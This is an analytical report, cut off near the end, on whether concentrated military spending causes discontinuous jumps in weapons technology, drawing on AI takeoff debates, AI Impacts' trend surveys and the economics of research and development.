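# Whether concentrated military spending produces discontinuous gains in weapons technology

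## The claim and how it can be tested

Military spending is concentrated when one country or one project accounts for a large share of national or world spending on weapons. Weapons mostly improve gradually, as guns gain range and aircraft gain speed, but occasionally a new one is far better than earlier progress would have led people to expect. The standard example is the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The United States built it during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that cost billions of dollars. Technology forecasters disagree about whether the money produced that jump, and about whether concentrated spending usually produces jumps.

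The bluntest version of the claim comes from an online discussion on 21 September 2021 among three AI forecasters, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held that important technologies nearly always improve gradually because so many people are already working on them. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to arrive far more abruptly. Christiano asked him to name any technology other than nuclear weapons with such a sudden effect, and later explained why the bomb did not trouble him much. He wrote that it was "extremely non-coincidental" that the bomb came from a country "practically outspending the whole rest of the world" on technology for killing people, and that it took a large fraction of that country's resources for the purpose.

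He took much of this back almost at once. He wrote that the United States accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. He gave no source for either figure, and "total" could mean American or world spending. The project was a small part of the war effort either way, since 2% of American munitions spending would be about 0.7% of the world's, and 2% of the world's would be nearly 6% of America's.

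After those corrections, the bomb alone is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that seven powers could each have built it first. If spending made no difference, the United States had a one-in-seven chance of being first, about 14%. If each power's chance was proportional to its munitions spending, the United States had a 35% chance. An American bomb is then two and a half times as likely if spending mattered as if it did not, which should make a doubtful reader only slightly more confident that it mattered. Christiano's sentence, read literally, also concerns only where the bomb came from. Whether heavy spending causes a jump, or makes it larger, is a separate and harder question.

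Yudkowsky had raised a different difficulty four minutes before Christiano made the claim. He asked whether Christiano would write off the atomic bomb too. He said there was surely some graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially one that measured destruction per dollar spent across the whole industry instead of destruction per bomb. A week earlier, in another published exchange with Christiano, he had made the general point that one can find some step that looks continuous in any process. His example was that an hour before physicists in Chicago had the first nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. Yudkowsky granted that this was a precursor but denied that it mattered.

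Likewise, anyone who favors sudden jumps can search for a graph that shows them. The only way to guard against such selection is to define "concentrated" and "gain" before looking at the record.

### What "concentrated" can mean

Christiano's 35% is a share of world spending. It measures how far one country outspends its rivals, and it matters most if every dollar spent on weapons research has the same chance of producing a breakthrough. The Manhattan Project's couple of percent is probably a share of one country's budget, which measures how much a government gave up for one weapon. A country can rank high on one measure and low on the other. A poor country might put half its weapons budget into a single missile and still account for a thousandth of world spending, while a superpower can outspend every rival but spread the money over hundreds of routine programmes.

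People also call spending concentrated when it rises very fast. A budget that grows tenfold in three years may pay for easy improvements that nobody had bothered with before. If the same sum were spread over decades, those improvements would have been made gradually. Christiano gave this kind of explanation for the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. Earlier teams had invested extremely little in Go programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into its prototype than any of them. The sums were enormous for computer Go, though trivial compared with world research spending.

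Pooling is something else again: one management controls the money, instead of several competing groups. It matters where a technology has a threshold, a level of investment below which it yields nothing usable. If a bomb needs a factory that costs a billion dollars, ten teams with a hundred million each will build no bomb. One management need not mean one idea, though. When the leaders of the Manhattan Project faced a choice between approaches they repeatedly pursued all of them in parallel, according to the essay *reflections on making the atomic bomb*. Uranium enrichment by several methods at once made up around half the project's cost, as Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, notes. (Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI.)

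The Manhattan Project is a mixed case on these measures. Its pooling and speed of growth were extreme, but its share of the munitions budget was small, and its sponsor had a large but not overwhelming share of world munitions spending. Finding that big military powers tend to lead in weapons would therefore not show whether a crash programme, meaning a project with exceptional money and priority to reach one technical goal quickly, tends to produce a leap.

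### What counts as a gain

A weapon can improve on a measured property, such as top speed or explosive energy per kilogram, or in value for money, such as destruction per dollar. It can also add to military power, the ability to win a war or make a rival back down. These improvements don't always occur together. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but finds no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

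In the companion piece *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) ranked possible metrics by how close they come to what a government wants. If the aim is to explode things cheaply, energy per dollar is a better measure than energy per kilogram. Destruction per dollar is closer to what a government wants, and the effect on the chance of winning the war is closer still. Grace guessed that progress gets smoother as the metric approaches what people care about, since that is where they search hardest for small improvements. She noted that the bomb might be an exception, because one aircraft could carry a nuclear weapon where a conventional raid needed many, and aircraft and crews appeared to cost much more than the bombs. The full cost of an attack may therefore have dropped more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. Figures are hardest to find for the metrics closest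 to what a government wants.

A further complication is that military power depends on what rivals have. Christiano's earlier post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, compared nuclear and conventional bombing by cost per ton of TNT and by cost per death. It separately asked how long a lead in nuclear weapons would have to be to give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the leader could impose its will on all rivals. Christiano guessed that four years would be enough and that two probably would not, but commenters disputed whether even four would be enough.

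Power can also shift suddenly while the underlying technology improves at a steady pace. A bomber whose range grows by 5% a year becomes a different threat in the year it can first reach the enemy's capital. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the invented example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone who later found the right metric would still see one unbroken trend. A jump in power therefore does not show that the technology jumped, and anyone who claims that spending caused a jump has to specify which kind.

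### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single step that puts a measured capability far above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 technology trends, expresses its size in years, that is, how many years the old trend would have needed to cover the step. For a linear trend, which adds the same amount each year:

size in years = (observed value − expected value) ÷ yearly progress

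For an exponential trend, which doubles at regular intervals:

size in years = doubling time × log₂(observed value ÷ expected value)

The expected value is the one the old trend would have reached by the date of the new weapon. So if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes up exactly what it missed, the size of the discontinuity is zero.

In a hypothetical example, the record range for a gun is 10 km in 1880 and 20 km in 1900, and a new gun fires 80 km in 1920. If the earlier trend is linear, range was growing by 0.5 km a year and the expected record in 1920 was 30 km. The new gun exceeds that by 50 km, which is a discontinuity of 100 years at the earlier rate. If the trend is exponential, range was doubling every 20 years and the expected record was 40 km. The new gun fires twice that far, which is one extra doubling, or a discontinuity of 20 years.

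The same three records give a jump of a century or two decades, depending on the curve, and two early data points can't settle which curve is right. Under the working rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers lean towards an exponential curve when the data are ambiguous, ignore steps of less than ten years, and call a step of a hundred years or more large. They also judge a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie outside any plausible continuation of it. The invented gun's jump would not be robust at either size.

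A field's earlier rate of progress matters as much as the size of the jump, because the same jump equals more years of progress in a slow field. A result four times the expected value counts as 200 years of progress if the metric had been doubling once a century, but only four years if it had been doubling every two years.

Christiano did a calculation of this kind in the 2021 discussion. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the Go programs of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so 16 years of progress had happened in five, 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano cut this to between seven and nine years to allow for faster hardware and inflated ratings, then settled on ten. Earlier that day he had granted only five. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had adjusted the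 scale afterward to make the jump look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. A test of the spending claim should meet the same standard by using a metric that people were already tracking before the jump.

A lasting change in the rate of progress is different from a discontinuous gain. Grace gives the example of jet-propelled cars. The first ones to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, but by AI Impacts' figures the land speed record then rose by 164 miles per hour per year, up from 1.8 shortly before. Heavy spending could easily speed up a weapon's progress in this way without producing a discontinuous gain.

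Sparse data can make faster but steady progress look like a discontinuity. If a secret programme triples the pace of progress for five years and reveals nothing until the end, outsiders will see fifteen years' worth of progress after only five and record a ten-year discontinuity, even though the programme's engineers saw steady improvement.

### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

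If concentrated spending produces discontinuities, robust ones should be more frequent and larger where spending is concentrated than where many groups share it. Crash programmes, including forgotten ones, should usually end in a jump. The claim would be stronger if the jumps appeared in value for money or military power, and not only in the property the designers maximised.

Expensive programmes that produced ordinary weapons, or none, would count against the claim. So would jumps of similar size from small, cheap efforts, or a record in which the biggest spenders came first no more often than countries with far smaller budgets. AI Impacts picked trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, so its totals overstate how common jumps are. A list of famous weapons projects would overstate this for the same reason.

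Even a strong association between spending and jumps would not show which caused the other. Grace suggested that governments may spend heavily because they expect a jump. She attributed the nuclear bomb's jump to physics, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and a weak first bomb was not practical. She argued that if humanity had put a tiny effort into nuclear weapons every year for centuries, it would have had no bombs for a long time and then very powerful ones. Christiano had made much the same point about energy densities in his earlier post, so spending was only part of his explanation.

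Spending can still affect when a jump comes. Under the formulas, if the same weapon arrives five years later, the discontinuity is exactly five years smaller, because the old trend has had five more years to rise. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* holds that the Manhattan Project's leaders saved time rather than money whenever they had to choose, and that other countries later built bombs, or came close, at much lower cost. Those countries had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. But even if American spending brought the bomb forward by twenty years, that would account for only twenty years of a discontinuity of thousands of years. A defender of the claim would have to show that the spending did more than make the bomb arrive earlier.

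## What theory predicts when spending is concentrated

Economists usually assume that research has diminishing returns, so that doubling the money speeds progress up without doubling its pace. The simplest formula for this is:

pace of progress = constant × spending^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) stands for the returns to research spending and normally lies between 0 and 1. Doubling spending doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0.

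Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.5. A government that spends ten times the usual amount then speeds up progress by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. In four years its engineers make about 12.6 years of normal progress, which puts them about 8.6 years ahead of the old trend. That is below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. To get 100 years ahead in four years, they would need to make 104 years of progress, at 26 times the normal pace, which would take 676 times the money (26 squared). A government can increase spending that much in a field where almost nobody has spent anything, but not in one where it already spends heavily.

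### Estimates of the returns

The true value of λ may well be lower than 0.5. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and got an average of around 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, and lower in samples of rich countries only. The choice of λ makes an enormous difference to what a crash programme can do:

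| λ | Pace with ten times the money | Lead after four years | Money needed for a 100-year lead in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times normal | 2.3 years | about 12 million times normal |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times normal | 8.6 years | 676 times normal |
| 1 | 10 times normal | 36 years | 26 times normal |

Even with no diminishing returns at all, a tenfold increase for four years doesn't come close to a century of progress.

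One reason for low returns is that researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Another is that part of a surge in spending goes to higher wages and prices. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that doubling spending does not necessarily double effective research, especially in a field that already absorbs substantial resources. The extra researchers may also be less productive than existing ones.

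The estimates are shaky, however. Most of them rest on a fuller version of the formula, which Erdil and colleagues call the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. If β is above zero, a steady growth rate takes more and more research. Computer chips are the best-known case. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times the resources it took in the 1970s, according to a figure from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his collaborators, reported in Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, but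 accept that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth in most sectors.

When research input grows steadily, the equation's growth rate settles at λ × (growth of input) ÷ β. Decades of steady data therefore reveal only the ratio of λ to β. A field where money has weak effects and problems stay easy can grow at the same rate as one where money has strong effects and problems get harder fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.1 for β across the whole economy, assuming that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same growth rates would imply a β of about 1.55. This difference hardly matters for long-run growth, but what a four-year crash programme can achieve depends mostly on λ. Erdil and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot rule out a λ of zero, because none of their measures of research input helps to explain the observed progress.

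Rising difficulty has little effect on a small advance but makes a very large one much more expensive. If λ is 0.5 and normal research input grows by 4% a year, the tenfold programme makes 11.7 years of progress instead of 12.6. But a 100-year lead would take about 7,000 times the money instead of 676 times, because the engineers would have to solve a century of increasingly hard problems in four years.

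Both formulas allow progress to speed up or slow down, but not to jump. Erdil and colleagues encountered this problem when they charted the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency mostly rose gradually, with small fluctuations, but jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A model of steady drift and random noise could not reproduce this, so the researchers used one that allows jumps. The jump came from a new method, and a forecaster cannot tell from the size of a research budget when such a method will appear.

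### The price of speed

Economists have also studied weapons development directly, by asking how much more a project costs if its sponsor wants it sooner. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer drew on histories of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products. They proposed that cost rises at an increasing rate as the schedule is shortened. Scherer reviewed the reasons in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A sponsor can assign more people, but each adds less than the one before. Engineers can start a later stage before earlier tests are complete, but they may have to redo that stage. The sponsor can also pay for several approaches at once, knowing that most of the work will be wasted.

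General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, and that the quickest way was also the cheapest. He was partly right, even according to Peck and Scherer's own curve. A project has overheads for as long as it runs, so finishing sooner saves money up to a point. Once the sponsor has removed needless delay, going faster raises the cost.

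Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, examined the same curve for 29 product innovations. They analysed what determines how sharply costs rise as the schedule shrinks, and compared each project's actual duration with the most profitable duration. The comparison is valid only if the managers' estimates were correct.

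All this work concerns when a given product is ready, so a government that pays double to get a missile in five years instead of eight adds only three years to any discontinuity. Peck and Scherer also reasoned that the more valuable a weapon is, the faster its sponsor should develop it. If sponsors follow that advice, they will spend the most on speeding up the most important weapons, and historians will find big spending alongside big advances even where the spending only saved a few years.

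### Several approaches at once

Only a sponsor with plenty of money can afford many parallel approaches. The classic model of them is from 1961, by Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force. Scherer goes through its main example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will turn out well. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design that will still work in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

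With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the Air Force has a 64% chance of at least one good design. The expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, to $88 million, because the second prototype costs less than it is expected to save by reducing the risk of having to finish a poor design. Five prototypes give a 92% chance of a good design and cut the expected time to about 42 months, but raise the expected cost to about $104 million.

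After that, more money achieves almost nothing. Even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 to finish, so a thousand prototypes could not get the fighter into service in less than 40 months. The most that unlimited parallel funding can save, compared with a single prototype, is 18 months. (Scherer notes that Nelson left out the patient option. Building up to three prototypes one after another, and stopping at the first good one, costs only $80.4 million but takes nearly 66 months.)

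Parallel funding can save much more time when each approach is unlikely to work. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and it takes 60 of them to reach a 95% chance that at least one will work. If each project lasts a year, a sponsor who tries one at a time will wait 20 years on average, while one who funds all 60 at once will probably succeed in the first year. Funding them all at once therefore saves about 19 years, a far better return than the formula with λ at 0.5 would suggest.

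Much of that gain is available for less money. Scherer calculated that the cheapest way to spread the 60 projects over six periods was to start with 6 and then, as long as nothing worked, try 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. If each period lasted a year, this schedule would on average take just under three years and fund about 23 projects. Funding all 60 immediately would save about two years but cost more than two and a half times as much.

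These sums also hold only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Scherer warned that a single organisation may favour certain broad technical approaches, which would make its parallel projects alike. If 60 projects rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail. This is a disadvantage of putting one management in charge of the money. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn independent and competing efforts as wasteful.

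*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND memorandum (Nelson, 1959), described the conditions that favour parallel work: the sponsor wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb met at least the first two. Scherer recounts that American officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for it, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Their ranking changed several times. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. A country that could afford only one method might easily have chosen the centrifuge.

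Parallel funding can also improve the result itself if the projects vary widely in quality. Scherer simulated a research programme as darts thrown at a board of 100 possible payoffs, most of them small and a few huge. Across 40 such boards, the average payoff was about $7,000, while the best payoff on each board averaged about $335,000, nearly 50 times as much. A sponsor that funds enough projects therefore has a good chance of hitting one of the rare large payoffs. However, the simulation modelled profits, which are known to be very uneven, and weapons performance may vary less. A sponsor that funded projects more slowly would also hit the large payoffs eventually.

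### Thresholds, entry costs and late discoveries

Concentrated spending produces a jump in capability, rather than the same gradual gains sooner, only if something prevents people from building the intermediate versions. Sometimes the obstacle is physical. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Lamoreaux (2025), in *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere*, expresses the critical mass as a threshold, the size at which the number of neutrons stays constant over time. Above it, the number grows exponentially.

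Small differences around such a threshold have extreme effects. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) describes a reactor in which each generation of neutrons is 1% larger than the last and lasts about a thousandth of a second. The number of neutrons grows 22,000-fold in one second. If each generation were 1% smaller, the number would shrink by the same factor. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Enrico Fermi set the multiplication factor of the first reactor, which his team built in Chicago, at 100.06%, just above the threshold. Its radioactivity doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on neutrons that emerge with a delay, but it had risen 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

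A government that pays for nine-tenths of a critical mass does not have even a weak nuclear weapon, so the last tenth of the spending seems to produce the entire gain. The energy of the explosion depends on the physics of the material and the design of the bomb, and spending twice as much to reach the threshold does not double it.

Pooling money can also save time when the obstacle is financial. Suppose it takes $2 billion to develop the first working version of a new weapon. Ten rival groups that each spend $10 million a year would need 200 years working separately, or 20 if they pooled their money. A government that spent $1 billion a year would need two. A formula with smoothly diminishing returns can't describe this, because the first $1.9 billion yields nothing usable. Without concentrated spending, the weapon might not appear in anyone's lifetime, which makes this the best theoretical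 case for the view that concentration matters.

A high entry cost leads to a discontinuous gain only if the resulting weapon is also far better than existing ones. A new chip factory costs billions, but its chips are usually only somewhat better than the previous generation. A large jump can occur when a technology must reach a minimum level of performance before it is any use for a given purpose. Aircraft, for example, could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way.

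The remaining obstacle is ignorance of what is possible. People normally notice an opportunity when it is barely worth pursuing, build a poor version cheaply and improve it as the rewards grow. But suppose a weapon would have been worth $1 million to governments in 1900 and $1 billion in 1940, and nobody knew it was possible until 1940. The first project could then start with a billion dollars and skip 40 years of feeble versions. Spending in the new field would rise from nothing to an enormous sum almost at once, so the 676-fold increase in the formula is no longer absurd. The usual example is nuclear fission, which physicists discovered just before World War II. In such a case the money does speed up progress, but so much money is available, and so much progress is left to make, because the discovery came late.

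### Why crowded fields should improve gradually

Christiano's general case against sudden jumps is that these obstacles are rare in fields that people care about. During the 2021 discussions he reduced it to two beliefs. He considered it a strong fact about technology that doing anything valuable generally takes a lot of work, and a slightly weaker fact about people that more of them work on a problem when the returns are bigger. Many groups are therefore already searching in a valuable field, and somebody will find and use a 10% improvement before anybody finds a way to double performance.

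The returns formula gives the same result. Suppose again that λ is 0.5, and that a government adds $1 billion a year to a field. If the field already received $10 million a year, total spending rises 101-fold and the pace of progress about tenfold, so after four years the field is 36 years ahead of its trend. If it already received $10 billion a year, spending rises by a tenth and the pace by about 5%, so after four years the field is about ten weeks ahead. The same increase is therefore far more likely to produce a large discontinuity in a neglected field. This counts against the idea that the biggest military budgets produce the biggest jumps, because great powers spend most of their money on ships, aircraft and missiles that their rivals are also working hard to improve.

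There is good support for the belief that more valuable problems attract more effort. Nelson's survey of the literature, *The Economics of Invention* (1959), concluded that perceived profit strongly motivates invention, and that scientific knowledge affects an invention's cost and so its profitability. Scherer likewise observed that several investigators tend to work on an important problem in parallel. But inventors can respond only to profits they perceive, so they could not start work on nuclear weapons until the relevant physics was known.

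Christiano also argued that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. In a large field, people notice a new approach and invest heavily in it well before it catches up, so observers can see two gradual curves heading towards a crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane fits this pattern because, in his view, it needed a great deal of improvement before it was important, which was also why so few people had been working on it.

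A critic in an online exchange objected that this argument could be used to explain away any surprise. If a small group made a huge advance with a new technique, Christiano's defenders could say afterwards that the wider field was crowded but the technique was not. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in measuring research effort. The number of people working on leading chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, and either growth rate might be the right one to use. Christiano replied to the critic that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at any task people cared about a lot. This prediction can be proved wrong because it depends on how much people care about the task, not on how crowded the technique is.

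Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's conclusion also depended on the breakthrough costing something like $100 billion, several parties investing $10 billion first, and $10 billion already bringing large benefits because there were no big thresholds. He thought that 20 or even 200 people were sometimes needed, but that a core group of researchers often does not scale well past 50. If he is right, λ is close to zero for the most important part of the work, and a government could not buy a breakthrough by hiring thousands more researchers. Yudkowsky expected jumps, but his reasons give little support to the view that money causes them.

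### Physics and starting odds

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussions, went further and questioned whether the history of other technologies was very relevant. He argued that what people find impressive has no effect on what physics allows. He imagined an alien who arrives in 1800 and announces that completely new physics will one day make it possible to build bombs that destroy cities. A listener who wanted to estimate the power of those bombs should try to work out the physics, however roughly, and would learn almost nothing from the historical growth of ships and buildings.

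Bensinger applied the same reasoning to cost. Physics determined that the bomb needed rare materials, many scientists and a vast industrial effort. Had the physics been different, a lone researcher might have built an equally powerful bomb in secret. On this view, the size of the Manhattan Project and the power of its bomb both followed from nuclear physics, and neither explains the other. Bensinger also pointed out that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect undiscovered physics, so surprises are still possible when there are many well-funded competitors.

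Richard Ngo, another participant, thought history could still teach something about people. For example, if great leaps of insight have been rare, inventors are more likely to take a route that does not need one. Bensinger answered that this would not help predict the bomb's explosive yield, which depends on how the bomb works and not on how clever its inventors had to be.

Rohin Shah defended using history as a starting point. If one technology in 20 has had some dramatic property, such as a sudden large effect on the world, then someone who knows nothing else about a new technology should give it about a 5% chance of having that property, and revise that estimate as they learn more. He compared this to a random claim that a woman named Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her house. The claim deserves less than a 10% chance at first, more if Alice loves Halloween, and close to certainty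 once somebody has seen the skeleton. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" was the kind of detail that should raise the estimate for a bomb, but he saw no comparable detail for AI, the technology the group was really arguing about.

One detail about a technology can greatly change the estimated chance that it will jump. In an invented example, that chance starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If new physics is ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, learning that a technology involves new physics raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If it is a hundred times as common, the odds rise to 100 to 19, or 84%. Shah and Bensinger could therefore accept the same rule and still disagree widely, because the answer depends on how much more common the detail is among technologies that jump, and there are few jumps to estimate that from.

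Christiano's conclusion holds only if people can see a technology's value early and inferior versions are already of some use. Yudkowsky and Bensinger need a case where one of those conditions fails and physics allows a large gain once that barrier is crossed. Crediting the jump to concentrated spending also requires the barrier to be so expensive that smaller or divided budgets could not have crossed it for a very long time.

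## What surveys of long technology trends found

Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technology trends, from the length of bridges to the temperatures at which materials lose their electrical resistance. They began with about ninety suggestions, which came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a public offer of rewards. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported rewards of $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers took up the cases they could find data for, left about fifty suggestions unfinished, and excluded measures that nobody cares about.

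Because the researchers started from suspected jumps, AI Impacts treats its totals as a loose upper limit on how often similar technologies jump.

Measuring the jumps also involved judgement. At each new record, the researchers decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and calculated the past rate from two earlier records instead of fitting a line through all of them. They usually recognised a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. This is why the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 both count as very large jumps in the speed of a short message, although the first had already shown that a cable could work. Finally, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for each jump to count as robust.

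### How often technologies jumped

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that caused robust jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and five that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier trends were too irregular for that to be very surprising. Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large robust jump.

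In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump. Yet such jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend. They were 1.4% of new records, so each contributed roughly ten times as much as a typical record.

The yearly rate is the weaker of these figures, because it depends on how many poorly documented centuries a trend includes. Most of the jumps came after 1800, when records were better. Of the nine robust events since 1900, seven had happened by 1960. The world has spent far more on research since then, so larger total budgets don't seem to make jumps more common, although nine events are too few to be sure.

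Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends that had sharply changed pace at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin, when the record had recently stood at around 30. AI Impacts measured this as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The discovery followed a surprising find in a similar material the year before, which had set off a rush of work on these ceramics. Much of the effort came after that first breakthrough, so a historian who found heavy research alongside fast progress could easily reverse cause and effect.

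### Which measures jumped

In an earlier essay, Grace had guessed that progress is smoother on measures closer to what people want. The survey gives that guess some support. The researchers sorted their measures into features, which are desirable but not the main point of a product, and measures of overall performance or value. For example, the size of a ship is a feature, while the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day with a machine is close to the machine's purpose.

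AI Impacts found 88 jumps, including some that were not robust. Of these, 73 were in 16 trends that tracked features of products, or 4.6 jumps per trend. The six measures of product performance had two jumps in total, both smaller than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Three measures of value, which took account of cost, had none.

The difference is partly due to what historians can measure. A ship's length is easier to look up than its value to its owner is to reconstruct, so researchers are more likely to miss a jump in value. Grace acknowledged that, for some measures, it was clear from the start that a jump would be hard to find even if one had occurred. Still, the pattern weakens the case for inferring a leap in military power from a leap in speed, size or explosive energy.

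The first transatlantic telegraph shows that a technology can jump ahead of its trend for only a narrow range of uses. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. AI Impacts estimated that it was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### Who paid for the fifteen robust jumps

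AI Impacts did not sort its cases by who funded them, and Grace listed how effort affects jumps as a question for later work. The jump sizes in the table below are AI Impacts' estimates. The last three columns are this report's own reading of the historical record, and the military rankings are rough.

| Event | Size in years | Who paid | Military purpose? | Payer then the largest military spender? |
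|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Egyptian crown | No | Unknown |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | Private shareholders | No | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Mainly private investors, with some government help | No | No |
| HMS *Warrior*, 1860 | 77 by tonnage, 59 by weight | British navy | Yes | Unclear: Britain and France were close |
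| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Private investors | No | No |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | 54 | Mainly Gustave Eiffel and his backers, with a public subsidy | No | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | German military | Yes | Probably not, though among the largest |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Vickers, an aircraft maker, competing for a newspaper's prize | Civilian flight in a converted bomber | No |
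| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | A public port authority | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | US government | Yes | Yes |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 | British government | Research, partly military | No: the United States was |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | About 500 | Soviet government | Yes | Probably not: the United States was |
| Pellets fired into space, 1957 | 35 | US Air Force | Research with a military sponsor | Yes |
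| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | Mainly American civilian research grants | No | Unclear: the US and the Soviet Union were close |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | 90 | A Dubai property developer | No | No |

Eight of the fifteen large jumps had no military purpose, four were weapons, and three were mixed cases. The largest military spender of the day clearly paid for only two of them, the atomic bomb and a small scientific experiment in which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to throw metal pellets clear of the Earth. So large jumps do not require a huge military budget.

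The survey included too few weapons trends to show whether they jump more often than others. Only about six of the 38 trends measured weapons or warships. About four of those had a robust jump, compared with 12 of the other 32. But each of the four measured a single property, such as a ship's weight or an explosive's energy per kilogram, and trends of that kind jump most often anyway.

HMS *Warrior* and a sister ship were the first armoured warships with iron hulls. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) plausibly attributes the jump in ship size to the iron, since the navy's longest wooden ships were already straining at the seams. Britain had the larger navy, but it built *Warrior* in response to a French innovation, the *Gloire*, an armoured wooden ship launched in 1859. *Warrior* was far bigger than the *Gloire*, but size measures only part of a warship's fighting power.

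The Paris Gun was a German cannon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) gives its shells a peak height of 42.3 kilometres and measures the jump as equal to 227 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace's summary compares this height with a previous record of about one mile, but that must be a record for guns alone, since the altitude data include a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803. Unrecorded progress between 1893 and 1918 could make the jump smaller, though AI Impacts thought it unlikely to remove the jump entirely.

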